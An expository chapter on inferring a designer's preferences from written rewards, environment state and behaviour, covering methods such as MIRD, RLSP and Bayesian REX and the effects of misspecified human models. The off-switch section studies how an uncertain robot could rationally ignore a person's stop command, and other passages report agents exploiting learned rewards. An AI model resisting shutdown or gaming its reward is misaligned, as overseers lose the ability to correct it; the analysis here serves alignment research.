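| Method | Flights | Keeps combinations of weights | Keeps intermediate trade-offs | Keeps behaviour the sources agree on | Balances the two behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two rewards | $2 | No | No | If they agree on everything | No |
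| Assume normally distributed noise in each weight | $2, sometimes $6 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Blend the two rewards in varying proportions | All four | No | No | If they agree on everything | Roughly |
| Pick one combination of weights at random | $1, $2, $9 | Yes | No | If all combinations agree | Yes |
| Blend all combinations of weights | All four | Yes | Yes | If all combinations agree | Roughly |
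| MIRD | $1, $9 | No | No | Feature by feature | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | All four | Yes | Yes | If all combinations agree | Yes |

Blending the two rewards works for flights because there are only two features. With more features, blending mixes every weight in the same proportion, so it can't take the weight on price from one reward and the weight on legroom from the other.

A test in the simulated kitchen illustrates why no method meets all four requirements in full. One reward gives cake 3 points, the other gives toast 3 points, and both give pasta 1. Neither would lead the agent to make pasta, so if we trust what the rewards have in common, the agent should turn the flour into dough, which both cake and toast need. But if both 3s are mistakes, Alice wants pasta, and the agent should leave the flour alone. MIRD made the dough and MIRD-IF left the flour, and which choice is right depends on how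 much we trust the sources.

In another test, one reward gave toast 1 point and the other gave cake between 0.01 and 0.7. The agent should again have made dough and waited. Toast's larger reward determined the agent's choice less often with MIRD and MIRD-IF than with the simpler methods. Sometimes the agent did nothing because step 3 had given dough a negative weight. These results come from one small kitchen environment, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test the methods with an agent that asks questions.

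A balanced posterior also doesn't guarantee balanced behaviour. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a task with several conflicting rewards, where ordinary training settled on those with the most weight. The paper's method instead chose actions in proportion to the weights. That helps if the agent can try many answers, but an assistant buying one ticket would be picking at random.

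### Multiplying, widening and asking

Multiplication is right when Alice produced each piece of evidence separately and at least one candidate explains all of it reasonably well. Each source should have its own β. Ghosal and colleagues had seven people give demonstrations through slippery controls and also answer easier comparison questions. Fitting a separate β for each kind of feedback led to better rewards than setting both to 1, especially when the robot could choose which kind to request. In simulations, a fitted β also partly made up for short-sighted demonstrators, but not for overly optimistic ones.

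If no candidate explains all the evidence, the posterior should be wider. Lowering β is the easiest way to widen it, but it isn't enough for the flights. At β = 0.1, the probability of (−5, −5) falls to 64%, yet Alice's two stated rewards still get only about 3% each. Another option is to assume that large errors are fairly common. O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review proofs that models that assume this can reject a source that lies far from the rest, but they caution that the proofs don't yet cover models as complex as those people use in practice. With two equally trusted sources there is no majority, so the posterior may instead form two peaks.

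MIRD suits an agent that has to act in the environment where it got its evidence, if we trust the behaviours both sources recommend. MIRD-IF is safer if the agent will move to a new environment, or if it can ask questions and needs the true reward among its candidates.

The assistant should ask Alice when the conflict affects what it does next and a mistake would be costly, as with a nonrefundable ticket. Two comparisons would settle the flight. The assistant can ask whether she prefers the $6 flight to the $2 one and, if she does, whether she would rather have the $9 flight. With the toast and the cake, it should also ask why her words and habits differ, so it knows which to trust next time.

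## Reading the designer's preferences from the state of the environment

Rob can learn something about what Alice wants by looking around before he asks her anything. Suppose she sends him to a door across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest route. Her reward covers only reaching the door quickly, and she never tested him near a vase, so the reward is no evidence of whether she minds breaking one. But Alice has been crossing this room for months and the vase is still intact. If she didn't mind breaking it, she would probably have knocked it over by now.

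Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned this reasoning into a method in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. People have usually arranged the places where robots work to suit themselves. Designers easily forget to write down preferences that their surroundings already satisfy, but Rob can hope to recover these by looking at the surroundings. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards. You know to leave it standing without being told, because someone must have built it and cared about it.

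### Adding up the possible pasts

The method is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It treats the state Rob finds on arrival, s₀, as the end of a trajectory that Alice began T steps earlier. Rob can't see that trajectory, so he adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end in s₀:

P(s₀ | w) = Σ P(s₋T) · Π π(aₜ | sₜ, w) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The sum runs over those pasts, and the product over the steps of each one. P(s₋T) is the probability of the starting state, π(aₜ | sₜ, w) is the probability that an Alice with true weights w takes action aₜ, and the last factor describes how the world responds to that action. Shah and colleagues assume that Alice tends to choose actions that lead to more reward, but makes mistakes.

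Suppose Alice has crossed the room once, and each step costs her 1 point. Breaking the vase is worth either 0 or −6 to her, and the probability of each route is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

| Route | Vase afterwards | Probability if she doesn't mind | Probability if she minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the vase, 2 steps | Broken | 78.7% | 0.9% |
| Around it on the carpet, 4 steps | Intact | 10.65% | 49.55% |
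| Around it on bare floor, 4 steps | Intact | 10.65% | 49.55% |

Rob finds the vase intact, which could have happened in two ways. Their combined probability is 21% if Alice doesn't mind breaking the vase and 99% if she does mind. If Rob started from even odds, he now thinks there is an 82% chance that she minds. If he knows the vase has survived three such crossings, and Alice planned each one separately, the probability rises to 99%.

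He learns almost nothing about the carpet. If Alice cares about the vase, the chance of finding it intact is 99.1%, and this rises only to 99.5% if she also enjoys the carpet enough to make that route 1 point better.

Jeon and colleagues treat the state as one more kind of choice, where each state Alice could have left behind stands for the average of the pasts that lead to it. In this example, with β = 1, their version gives 89%, while summing over pasts gives 82%. The sum gives a lower figure because it counts two ways to miss the vase and only one way to hit it, so an indifferent Alice could more easily have missed it by chance.

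RLSP searches for the single set of weights that best explains the state, given a prior, instead of keeping a posterior. Shah and colleagues also wrote a version that samples from the whole posterior, but they found it slower and noisier in early trials and did not pursue it.

### Tests in five small worlds

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with two penalties for side effects. The first discourages any change to the features Rob observed on arrival. The second, relative reachability, discourages actions that make other states harder to reach than they would have been if Rob had done nothing. In these tests, Rob knew where Alice had started.

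| World | Designed reward alone | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vase on the robot's route | Fails | Works | Works | Works |
| A toy train running around the room | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| Apples to pick, with a designed reward of zero | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
| A train that needs batteries, mentioned in the reward | Works | Works if the penalty is small | Works if the penalty is small | Works |
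| The same train, left out of the reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
| A vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Works | Works | Fails |

In the second world, the robot penalized for any change breaks the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP gives the train's position no weight, since the train moves regardless of what Alice wants. In the battery worlds, Alice began with two spare batteries and now has one, and the train is still running. RLSP infers that she wants it to run, so its robot fetches the remaining battery when needed. Both penalties treat using up a battery as damage.

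RLSP breaks the vase in the last world. Alice's route to her goal never went near the vase, so it would be intact whether or not she cared about it. RLSP is therefore correct to infer nothing about her preference from its condition, but Rob then acts on a weight close to zero as if Alice had told him she was indifferent. A cautious planner with a full posterior would have gone around the vase.

When Shah and colleagues instead assumed that Alice could have started anywhere, Rob avoided this vase too. Some of the pasts he now considered began at his own destination, and her shortest route from there would have led over the vase. This result was lucky, because those pasts never happened. In the other worlds, not knowing the starting state mostly weakened the inferred preferences, but Rob still behaved well.

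Rob also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. He learns little if he assumes too short a time, because one or two steps could serve many goals. With too long a time, he still recognises what to avoid but gets her tasks wrong. For example, if he assumes she has been acting for 100 steps, two apples in the basket suggest that she hardly cares about apples. In the battery world, the train would have stopped long ago without a fresh battery, so Alice must have waited until step 98 to supply it, and hardly any reward would lead her to do that.

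### Simulating backwards with learned models

RLSP can sum over every possible past in a small grid, but not for a robot with continuously moving joints. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces the exact sum with a sample of pasts. Its method, Deep RLSP, first trains a neural network to describe each state by 30 learned features, usually from recordings of random movement. It then trains two more networks to work backwards in time, one predicting the action that led to a state and the other predicting the state before that action.

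The method improves its estimate of the reward by repeating three steps:

1. Start from the observed state and simulate backwards to get some plausible pasts.
2. Start from where those pasts began and simulate forwards, using a policy trained on the current estimate.
3. Raise the weights of features that are more common in the backward runs, and lower the weights of those that are more common in the forward runs.

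If Rob currently believes Alice wants the vase broken, his forward runs will break it, while his backward runs have to end with it intact. The update therefore makes Rob value an intact vase more. The runs start at one step long and grow to ten.

Lindner and colleagues trained simulated robots on a known reward, then tried to recover the robots' behaviour from one or more states taken from their movements. The table gives the average reward over three runs when the method was given a single state. "Matching the state" means ignoring the past and rewarding features like those observed. GAIL, a standard imitation method, was also given the action and the next state.

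| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Matching the state | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| One-legged hopper | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

Deep RLSP, which simulates the past, did worse than a method that ignores it on three of the four tasks. The observed states include the speed of each joint, so matching one state from a running cheetah is nearly enough to make another cheetah run. Deep RLSP did better on the pendulum, but its three runs varied widely, and the training data for this task included recordings of an expert balancing the pendulum. The hopper's scores come from a version of the task that penalises falling. In the usual version, which ends when the robot falls, Deep RLSP scored 68 and GAIL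 991, partly because GAIL's hopper stood still or fell over slowly.

Inferring the past mattered more for unusual skills. From one state of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance and hop slowly forwards, although it sometimes fell. Training the cheetah just to match that state produced nothing like the original behavior. The researchers judged this by watching videos, because their numerical measure of similarity was inconclusive. Jumping was harder to learn, and the result came close to the original only with 50 states.

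The researchers could not extend the simulated past much beyond ten steps, because errors in the backward models built up. Agents could also exploit loopholes in the rewards inferred from the state of the world, just as they can with written rewards. When the researchers trained new policies at length on the rewards from the balancing and jumping tests, the cheetahs jumped erratically, fell over or did forward flips.

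### Joining the inferred reward to the written one

Rob can't simply maximise the inferred reward, because it favours leaving everything as it is. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, calls this a "status quo bias". Alice presumably gave Rob a task because she wants something to change. Shah and colleagues therefore add the two rewards:

final weights = inferred weights + λ × written weights.

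If λ is too low, Rob does nothing, and if it is too high, he ignores what he inferred. Sometimes no value works. Suppose Alice asks Rob to open a window, with a reward of 10 for an open window and −1 per step. He can walk two steps over the vase or four steps around it. He has inferred −12 for an open window, because it has been shut all winter, and −3 for a broken vase. With λ = 1, going around scores 6 − 12 = −6 and going over the vase scores 8 − 15 = −7, so he stays where he is, which scores 0. With λ = 2, the routes score 0 and 1, so he breaks the vase. Going around beats going over the vase only when λ is below 1.5, but then both routes score below 0.

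Shah and colleagues suggest separating Alice's goal from the conditions she kept to while pursuing it, and adding only the conditions to the written reward. Rob would then keep the penalty for the vase and drop the one for the window. This would also stop him from picking apples when she has asked for something else. They leave open how to separate the two, and suggest that Rob could instead tell Alice about the conflict and ask her.

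They also tried centring the prior for the inference on the written reward. This performed about as well as adding the rewards, and has a similar flaw. It assumes that Alice's past behaviour probably served the reward she has just written, but she may have written it to get something new.

The experiments offer little guidance on choosing λ. Lindner and colleagues put the weight on the inferred reward instead, and raised it from zero until the robot's behaviour changed. They could do this because they had deliberately chosen designed rewards that led to bad behaviour, whereas a real designer doesn't know in advance that her reward is wrong. The right weight also depends on the scale of each reward. Krasheninnikov and colleagues, for example, combined cake weights of 1 and about 0.1 in a kitchen test. The smaller weight came from RLSP, which had inferred it from a kitchen that already contained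 a cake.

A posterior from inverse reward design can be used to combine the evidence without λ. Shah proposes using the state of the world to form a prior that later evidence can update, and the order doesn't matter if the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose Rob reads Alice's reward and thinks there is a 20% chance that she cares about the vase. Going straight over it then has an expected reward of −2 − 0.2 × 6 = −3.2, which is better than the detour's −4. After he sees that the vase has survived one crossing, the probability rises to 54%. The expected reward of the straight route falls to −5.2, so he takes the detour.

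### Where the inference misleads

RLSP handles simple cases well when nobody could have changed some feature of the environment. If Alice could not have moved a pillar, its presence is equally likely under every reward, so Rob learns nothing from it. But people can care a great deal about things they didn't arrange. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there in spite of what people do, so RLSP would not infer that anyone wants it.

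Lack of time causes a similar problem. Lindner and colleagues mention Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. Rob could explain the mess correctly if his model included Bob's job and everything else Bob might have done with the time. If the model covers only the room, the best explanation is that Bob likes the mess, and Rob becomes more certain of this the longer the mess has been there.

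Rob can also mistake Alice's ignorance for a preference, because RLSP assumes that she knows what her actions lead to. Suppose her radiator is slowly cracking the piano next to it, and she hasn't noticed. If Rob understood how heat affects wood, it would infer that she doesn't mind the cracks, since she could have moved the piano at any time. The more things Rob knows that Alice doesn't, the more of these errors it will make.

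In the model, Alice also finishes what she is doing at the moment Rob arrives. If she is actually halfway through painting the kitchen, he may wrongly infer that she likes dust sheets on the furniture.

Lindner and colleagues point out that their method assumes only one person shapes the environment, whereas many people do in any realistic setting. If a flatmate keeps a bicycle in the hall, Rob may conclude that Alice wants it there, when she only puts up with it. He would be right to leave it alone, even though he had misread her preference. The person who wrote the reward may also never have been in the house. A vacuum cleaner's designer works for a company, while the intact vase is evidence of what the owner wants. Multiplying the evidence from the designed reward by the evidence from the state of the house assumes that the designer and the owner have the same true reward.

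### Tidying robots and language-model agents

Recent work on household robots uses the same kind of evidence without simulating the past. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, had 72 people arrange household objects in pictures of fridges, shelves and cupboards. A robot then had to put further objects where each person would. The best method used a language model to combine the person's earlier arrangements with the current one, and chose the right place 59% of the time. A method that used only the current arrangement was right 37% of the time, and 31% in unfamiliar kinds of furniture. That method also lacked a language model, so the missing history explains only part of the gap.

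These methods can also mistake accidents for preferences. Ramachandruni and Chernova warn that a mug someone happened to leave in the fridge can distort what their method infers. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, tested the effect of such accidents by misplacing two of the ten objects already in a room. The accuracy of the language-model method fell from 24.3% to 22.9%, while that of a small model trained on the user's earlier arrangements fell only from 37.0% to 36.9%. This suggests that occasional mistakes do little harm, but a language model generated the users and their rooms, and the test did not include habits that a person regrets. Collin and Ayub leave homes with several users to future work.

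Software agents can also inspect their environment for evidence of what a user wants. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, gave language models requests with unstated requirements that they could discover by checking the state of a simulated phone. In one scenario, a user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague by sharing the colleague's earphones, one each. The phone's sound balance is set far to the right, so the agent has to centre it or one of them will hear very little. The best of 16 models met every requirement in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. The researchers had kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed, so the figure understates how well these models would do on ordinary requests. Agents often failed because they acted without first checking settings and calendars they could access.

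## Checking whether the model of the designer is wrong

Every inference so far relies on a model of how people choose what to write or do. If the model is wrong, Rob can become more certain with each new piece of evidence and still be wrong about what Alice wants.

On the map where Rob can cross either four dirt cells or two grass cells, Alice's reward made him 88% sure that a grass cell is worth −3 to her and not −1. He assumed that she had compared both paths. If she never looked at the grass path, perhaps because it was off the edge of her screen, she would have written the same reward whatever she thought of grass, and Rob should have stayed at 50%. More maps of this kind make his error worse. After three such rewards, he is 99.8% sure that a grass cell is worth −3 to her.

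This is a misspecified model, one whose assumptions exclude the truth. Given enough evidence, Bayesian inference settles on the candidate whose predictions are closest to that evidence, even if they are poor. Suppose grass is worth −1 to Alice, the same as dirt, and she overlooks the grass path on half of her maps. She will write a dirt-path reward about 56% of the time. A grass weight of −3 predicts 88% and a weight of −1 predicts 12%, so both are far off, but −3 is closer. After 100 maps with 56 dirt-path rewards and 44 grass-path rewards, Rob's odds are about 26 billion to one in favour of −3.

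Giving Rob more candidates can hide the problem. A grass weight of about −2.1 predicts exactly 56%, so Rob would explain the designer's record perfectly and still believe that she finds grass twice as bad as dirt.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

It would help if Rob could learn Alice's habits along with her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that he can't do this from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward plus a "planner", which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. Watching the person in more environments doesn't solve this.

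One might hope to rule out such explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the reward. They show that three absurd explanations are always among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment.
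- The person wants to avoid doing exactly that, and always picks the worst action.

Each of these programs is only slightly longer than a description of the behaviour, which every explanation has to produce anyway. Reversing both the reward and the planner also gives an explanation of about the same length. For example, in Rob's formula, an Alice who likes dirt (+1) less than grass (+3) but has a β of −1 would write the dirt-path reward with the same 88% probability.

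The proof assumes a programming language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a reward, are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation of a person is much more complicated than the absurd ones. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want and what counts as a mistake, and that it can't get these assumptions from observation. Requiring β to be positive is one such assumption. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they presumably share many of these assumptions.

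### Which errors do harm

Someone has to choose these assumptions, so it matters how much damage a slightly wrong one does. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study an observer who knows a person's behaviour in one environment completely but has the wrong model of how it follows from the reward. They prove that an error is harmless exactly when the person behaves as the model would predict for some equivalent reward. For example, a wrong β is harmless because it has the same effect as rescaling all the rewards.

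| Model of the person | Errors that still leave all policies correctly ranked |
|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None |
| Takes better actions more often, to a degree set by β | A wrong β |
| Maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness | A wrong weight on the bonus |

The second model works for a wider range of behavior if the observer only needs to know which policies are best. It then gives the right answer for anyone who, in every state, takes the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally.

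Rob doesn't benefit fully from the result about β, because his candidates fix dirt at −1 and he sees only a few of Alice's choices.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a detour gains 900 points on its first step and loses 1,000 on its second. To someone with a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so they treat it like a detour that gains and loses nothing. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.99 will conclude that the detour is harmless, although under the person's actual reward it is worth −90 at that factor. With larger gains and losses, the error can be arbitrarily large even if the two factors are almost equal.

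Errors about the probabilities of an action's outcomes can do the same, but only if the reward depends on which outcome occurs, and Alice's doesn't.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far the inferred reward is from the true one on a scale from 0, where the two rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in the opposite order. An arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the world model can put the inferred reward about 0.5 from the true one, a distance typical of two unrelated rewards. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), these results are likely to apply to most models of behaviour.

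But these are worst cases over all possible rewards, and a sensible prior would give little weight to a bonus of 900 followed by a penalty of 1,000. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the candidate rewards might avoid some of the negative results, as long as the true reward is still a candidate.

### When better models lead to better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give grounds for more optimism, but they begin with another worst case. If actions can take any value in a range, they can always construct a hypothetical person who almost matches the assumed model but leads the learner to infer a badly wrong reward. They do this by making the person much more likely to take exactly the actions the learner has recorded. These actions cover such tiny intervals that the person's overall behaviour barely changes,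 but they are all the learner sees.

Real people are unlikely to have biases that match the recorded data so precisely. Hong and colleagues prove that under a condition called strong log-concavity,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person.

The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant c describes how sharply the log-probability of an action curves downwards as the reward's parameters change. If c is 0.5 and the model error is 0.01, the average squared error in the parameters is at most 0.04, so a typical parameter is off by 0.2 or less.

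In the proof, the true reward fits the data best under the true model, and the inferred reward fits it best under the assumed model. If the two models nearly agree, both rewards must fit the data almost equally well, and the curvature then implies that the rewards are close together.

Roughly, the condition means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a three-by-three grid where this condition fails. Going up from the centre is best when a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

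They also tested real behaviour by recording ten people playing Lunar Lander and training a program to imitate them. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the position of the landing pad, and its accuracy improved as the researchers made its model of the players more like the imitation program. This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, which left less room for error.

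Skalse and Abate object that the distance between two rewards' parameters is a poor measure of error. Two rewards can have very similar parameters but imply opposite preferences if all the parameters are close to zero. They also point out that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which is rarely the case.

Whether a bias is modelled correctly can matter more than whether people have it. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming the standard model did far more damage than the biases themselves. In one example, a person who can look only a few steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. A robot that assumes normal foresight concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

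### Options the designer never considered

If Alice overlooks the grass path, she has fewer options than Rob thinks. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye, and never notices the cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

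Freedman and colleagues tested such errors on four grids with lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from a limited set, and the robot assumed the person was choosing from a different set. In the table, regret is how much less true reward the robot earned than it would have if it had known the right set. Regret is negative when the error happened to help.

| Routes the robot assumed | Did the person have the best route in either set? | Mean regret |
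|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's routes | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's routes and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's routes and some others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's routes and more | No | 0.23 |
| Some of the person's routes and some others | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. These happen when the person picks the better of two bad options and the robot leaves the worse one out of the options it assumes the person had. For example, the person has only two long routes through lava and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumes that all the alternatives were shorter and had less lava, so it infers that the person likes long routes and lava.

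A written reward can mislead Rob in the same way. Participants in the Hungry Thirsty study tried only about four rewards each, so a designer's final version may be the least bad of a poor set. Freedman and colleagues suggest the robot should assume the person had too many options rather than too few. The assumed set is then more likely to include the bad alternatives the person rejected, though assuming too many can still have a downside, as the fourth row shows. If the person does something the robot thought impossible, the robot should fall back on a plan known to be safe.

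### Mistaking a designer for a teacher

Rob could also be wrong about whether Alice is trying to teach him. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives an example in which a person can walk on grass or pavement. If grass is allowed, someone who is just walking is equally likely to use either, but a teacher walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose a robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed, then sees the person on the pavement. It becomes 67% sure that grass is forbidden if it assumes the person is just walking, and certain if it assumes the person is teaching.

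Milli and Dragan prove that a robot never does better by mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher than by mistaking a teacher for an ordinary person. With an ordinary person, the robot does best if it expects one, so expecting a teacher cannot help. With a teacher, a robot that expects an ordinary person does at least as well as it would with an ordinary person, because the teacher chooses actions that help such a robot.

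Milli and Dragan checked this with data from 60 people who walked through grids of coloured tiles, some of which took away points. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their route. The robot guessed the penalties significantly less well when it wrongly assumed people were teaching than when it wrongly assumed they weren't. Even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that assumed teaching did slightly worse than the one that didn't, though this difference was not significant. Milli and Dragan think this may be because people differ in how much they teach. They also found that a model can predict people's behaviour better without leading to better guesses about what they want.

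The danger is that Rob will misread weights of 0. If he thinks Alice chose every number to teach him something, he will take a lava weight of 0 to mean that lava is harmless.

### Will an uncertain agent accept correction?

One hope for uncertain agents is that they will let people stop them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and two colleagues made this argument in a 2017 paper, *The Off-Switch Game*. Suppose Rob is about to take a route over lava that is 4 points better than the dirt route if lava is harmless and 2 points worse if it is harmful. The argument then goes as follows:

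1. Rob is unsure whether his plan is good. At even odds, going ahead gains him 1 point on average over the dirt route.
2. Alice knows whether it is good, and will stop him only if it isn't. If he lets her decide, he gains 4 points half the time and loses nothing otherwise, for an average of 2.
3. Rob's model of Alice is accurate enough for him to see this.
4. He therefore has a reason of his own to let her decide and to obey if she stops him.

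Critics reply that this reason weakens as the first premise stops being true. Suppose Alice is right 80% of the time. If Rob starts with even odds that lava is harmful, her command to stop makes him 80% sure that it is. The lava route is then worth 0.8 points less than the dirt route, so he stops. But if he had started with the chance of harm at 1%, her command would raise it to only 4%. The lava route would still be worth 3.8 points more than the dirt route, and he would ignore her.

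Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the general version of this the problem of fully updated deference. Once an agent has taken in all the evidence it expects to get, it acts on the average of its remaining candidate reward functions and expects no benefit from further correction.

Defenders can answer that Rob would be right to ignore her, because his beliefs imply a 96% chance that her command is a mistake. In *Should Robots Be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017 that a robot can serve a fallible person better by inferring her preferences than by following every order. But this answer relies on the third premise, and if Rob's model is misspecified, he can assign odds of billions to one in favour of something false. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2018) describes cases where a programmer's error in specifying the possible rewards removes the agent's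 incentive to obey a shutdown command.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that robots should look for signs that their model is wrong and lean towards obedience. Carey proposes making shutdown depend on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified part of the system works correctly. Carey's proposal seems safer, because Alice is likely to most need to stop Rob when his model of her has failed. Uncertainty can still give him an additional reason to obey.

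### Checks to run

The simplest check is to simulate designers with habits that Rob's model leaves out, such as overlooking paths, scoring states one at a time, or copying old rewards without testing them. If simulated designers overlook the grass path half the time, 63% of those who write the dirt-path reward have a grass weight of −3, compared with Rob's 88%. If they always overlook it, the share is 50%. The developers can use these results to see which habits matter most, then find out whether Alice has them.

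Rob can test his model of a real designer by predicting each revision before she makes it. In the earlier example, a grass weight of −3 predicted 88 dirt-path rewards out of 100, but Alice wrote 56. A weight of −2.1 passes this test, so Rob's predictions should also be tested on different maps. If the dirt path is eight cells long instead of four, that weight predicts a dirt-path reward only about 2% of the time, but Alice still writes one about half the time, whenever she misses the grass path. Good predictions don't guarantee good inferences, so another useful test is to give people a known goal, as in the Hungry Thirsty study, and check whether Rob can recover it from the rewards they write.

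Before he rescales his posterior, Rob should also check how probable the evidence was, because rescaling can hide a bad fit, as it did in the flight example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues. Any long record is improbable, so he should compare its probability with that of a typical record. Under a grass weight of −3, a typical sequence of 100 rewards has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, while Alice's sequence has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴.

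He can build this comparison into the inference by adding a catch-all hypothesis that Alice's choices have nothing to do with grass and are equally likely to go either way. If he gives it a prior of 10%, his confidence after one dirt-path reward falls only from 88% to 84%. After the 100 mixed rewards, the catch-all is far more probable than either original candidate, so he returns to roughly even odds on grass and should plan cautiously and ask.

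The catch-all doesn't help if Alice never sees the grass path. All 100 rewards she writes are then dirt-path rewards, which looks like a strong dislike of grass, and a candidate weight of −10 would predict those rewards almost perfectly. It is quicker to ask her whether she saw the other path, or to have the design software record which parts of each map were on her screen.

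## Scaling up beyond hand-made features

Most of the experiments so far used small grids or a handful of weights. Rob faces three obstacles if he has to infer what Alice wants from camera images or long tasks:

- To judge a candidate reward, he has to work out how an agent would behave under it, which can take hours.
- A weighted sum of features that somebody chose in advance may be unable to express what she wants.
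- A neural network can express far more, but it has too many weights for him to keep a full posterior over them.

Researchers have made progress on all three, but mostly with comparisons or observed behaviour as the evidence, not a written reward.

### Taking planning out of the inference

Planning can be very slow in video games. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) estimates that standard Bayesian IRL needs over ten hours of training to draw one sample from the posterior for an Atari game. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take more than a century.

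Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX) learns from recordings that someone has ranked. It treats each ranked pair as a reward-rational choice between two trajectories, so the normalising constant has only two terms. Learning requires no planning because the recordings already exist.

Learning from rankings doesn't always work best. In small grids, standard Bayesian IRL did significantly better than Bayesian REX when there were more than five optimal demonstrations and no imperfect ones to rank them against. Bayesian REX did better when all the demonstrations were imperfect.

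### From colours to learned features

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that a weighted sum of colours is unlikely to match what a designer wants. Suppose dirt is black and worth −1, grass is green and worth −3, and lava is red and worth −100. A weighted sum that fits these values needs a constant of −1, a green weight of −2 and a red weight of −99. A yellow target, which is an equal mix of red and green, would then be worth −102, so the robot would avoid it.

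He can fix this by adding a feature that multiplies red by green. With a weight of 112 on this feature, the target is worth 10 and the other values stay the same. Alice doesn't have to write this reward herself, because an agent can infer it from questions about simpler linear rewards, as in *Active Inverse Reward Design*.

Someone still has to think of multiplying red by green, and with thousands of pixels that is hopeless. Bayesian REX has a neural network learn the features. The network first practises on the ranked recordings and on four tasks that need no human labels:

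- work out which action led from one screen to the next
- predict the next screen
- estimate how far apart in time two screens are
- reconstruct a screen from its features.

Brown and colleagues then freeze everything except the last layer, which computes a weighted sum of 64 learned features, so the posterior covers only those 64 weights. The program adds up the features of each recording once and can then score each new candidate set of weights with a few multiplications. With 12 recordings, which make 66 pairs, it drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

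Agents trained on the average of these rewards beat the best recording in all five Atari games tested, without seeing the game's score. In Breakout, they averaged 391, compared with 32 for the best recording.

The posterior can also reveal when an agent exploits the learned reward. The table compares several agents' predicted rewards with their actual scores. An agent's 5th percentile is the value that only 5% of the sampled rewards place it below.

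| Game and agent | Mean predicted reward | 5th percentile | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best partly trained agent | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout, best partly trained agent | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |

In Beam Rider, an agent that does nothing survives for almost 100,000 steps and collects a little learned reward at each one. It therefore looks like the best agent by the mean, but it is by far the worst by the 5th percentile.

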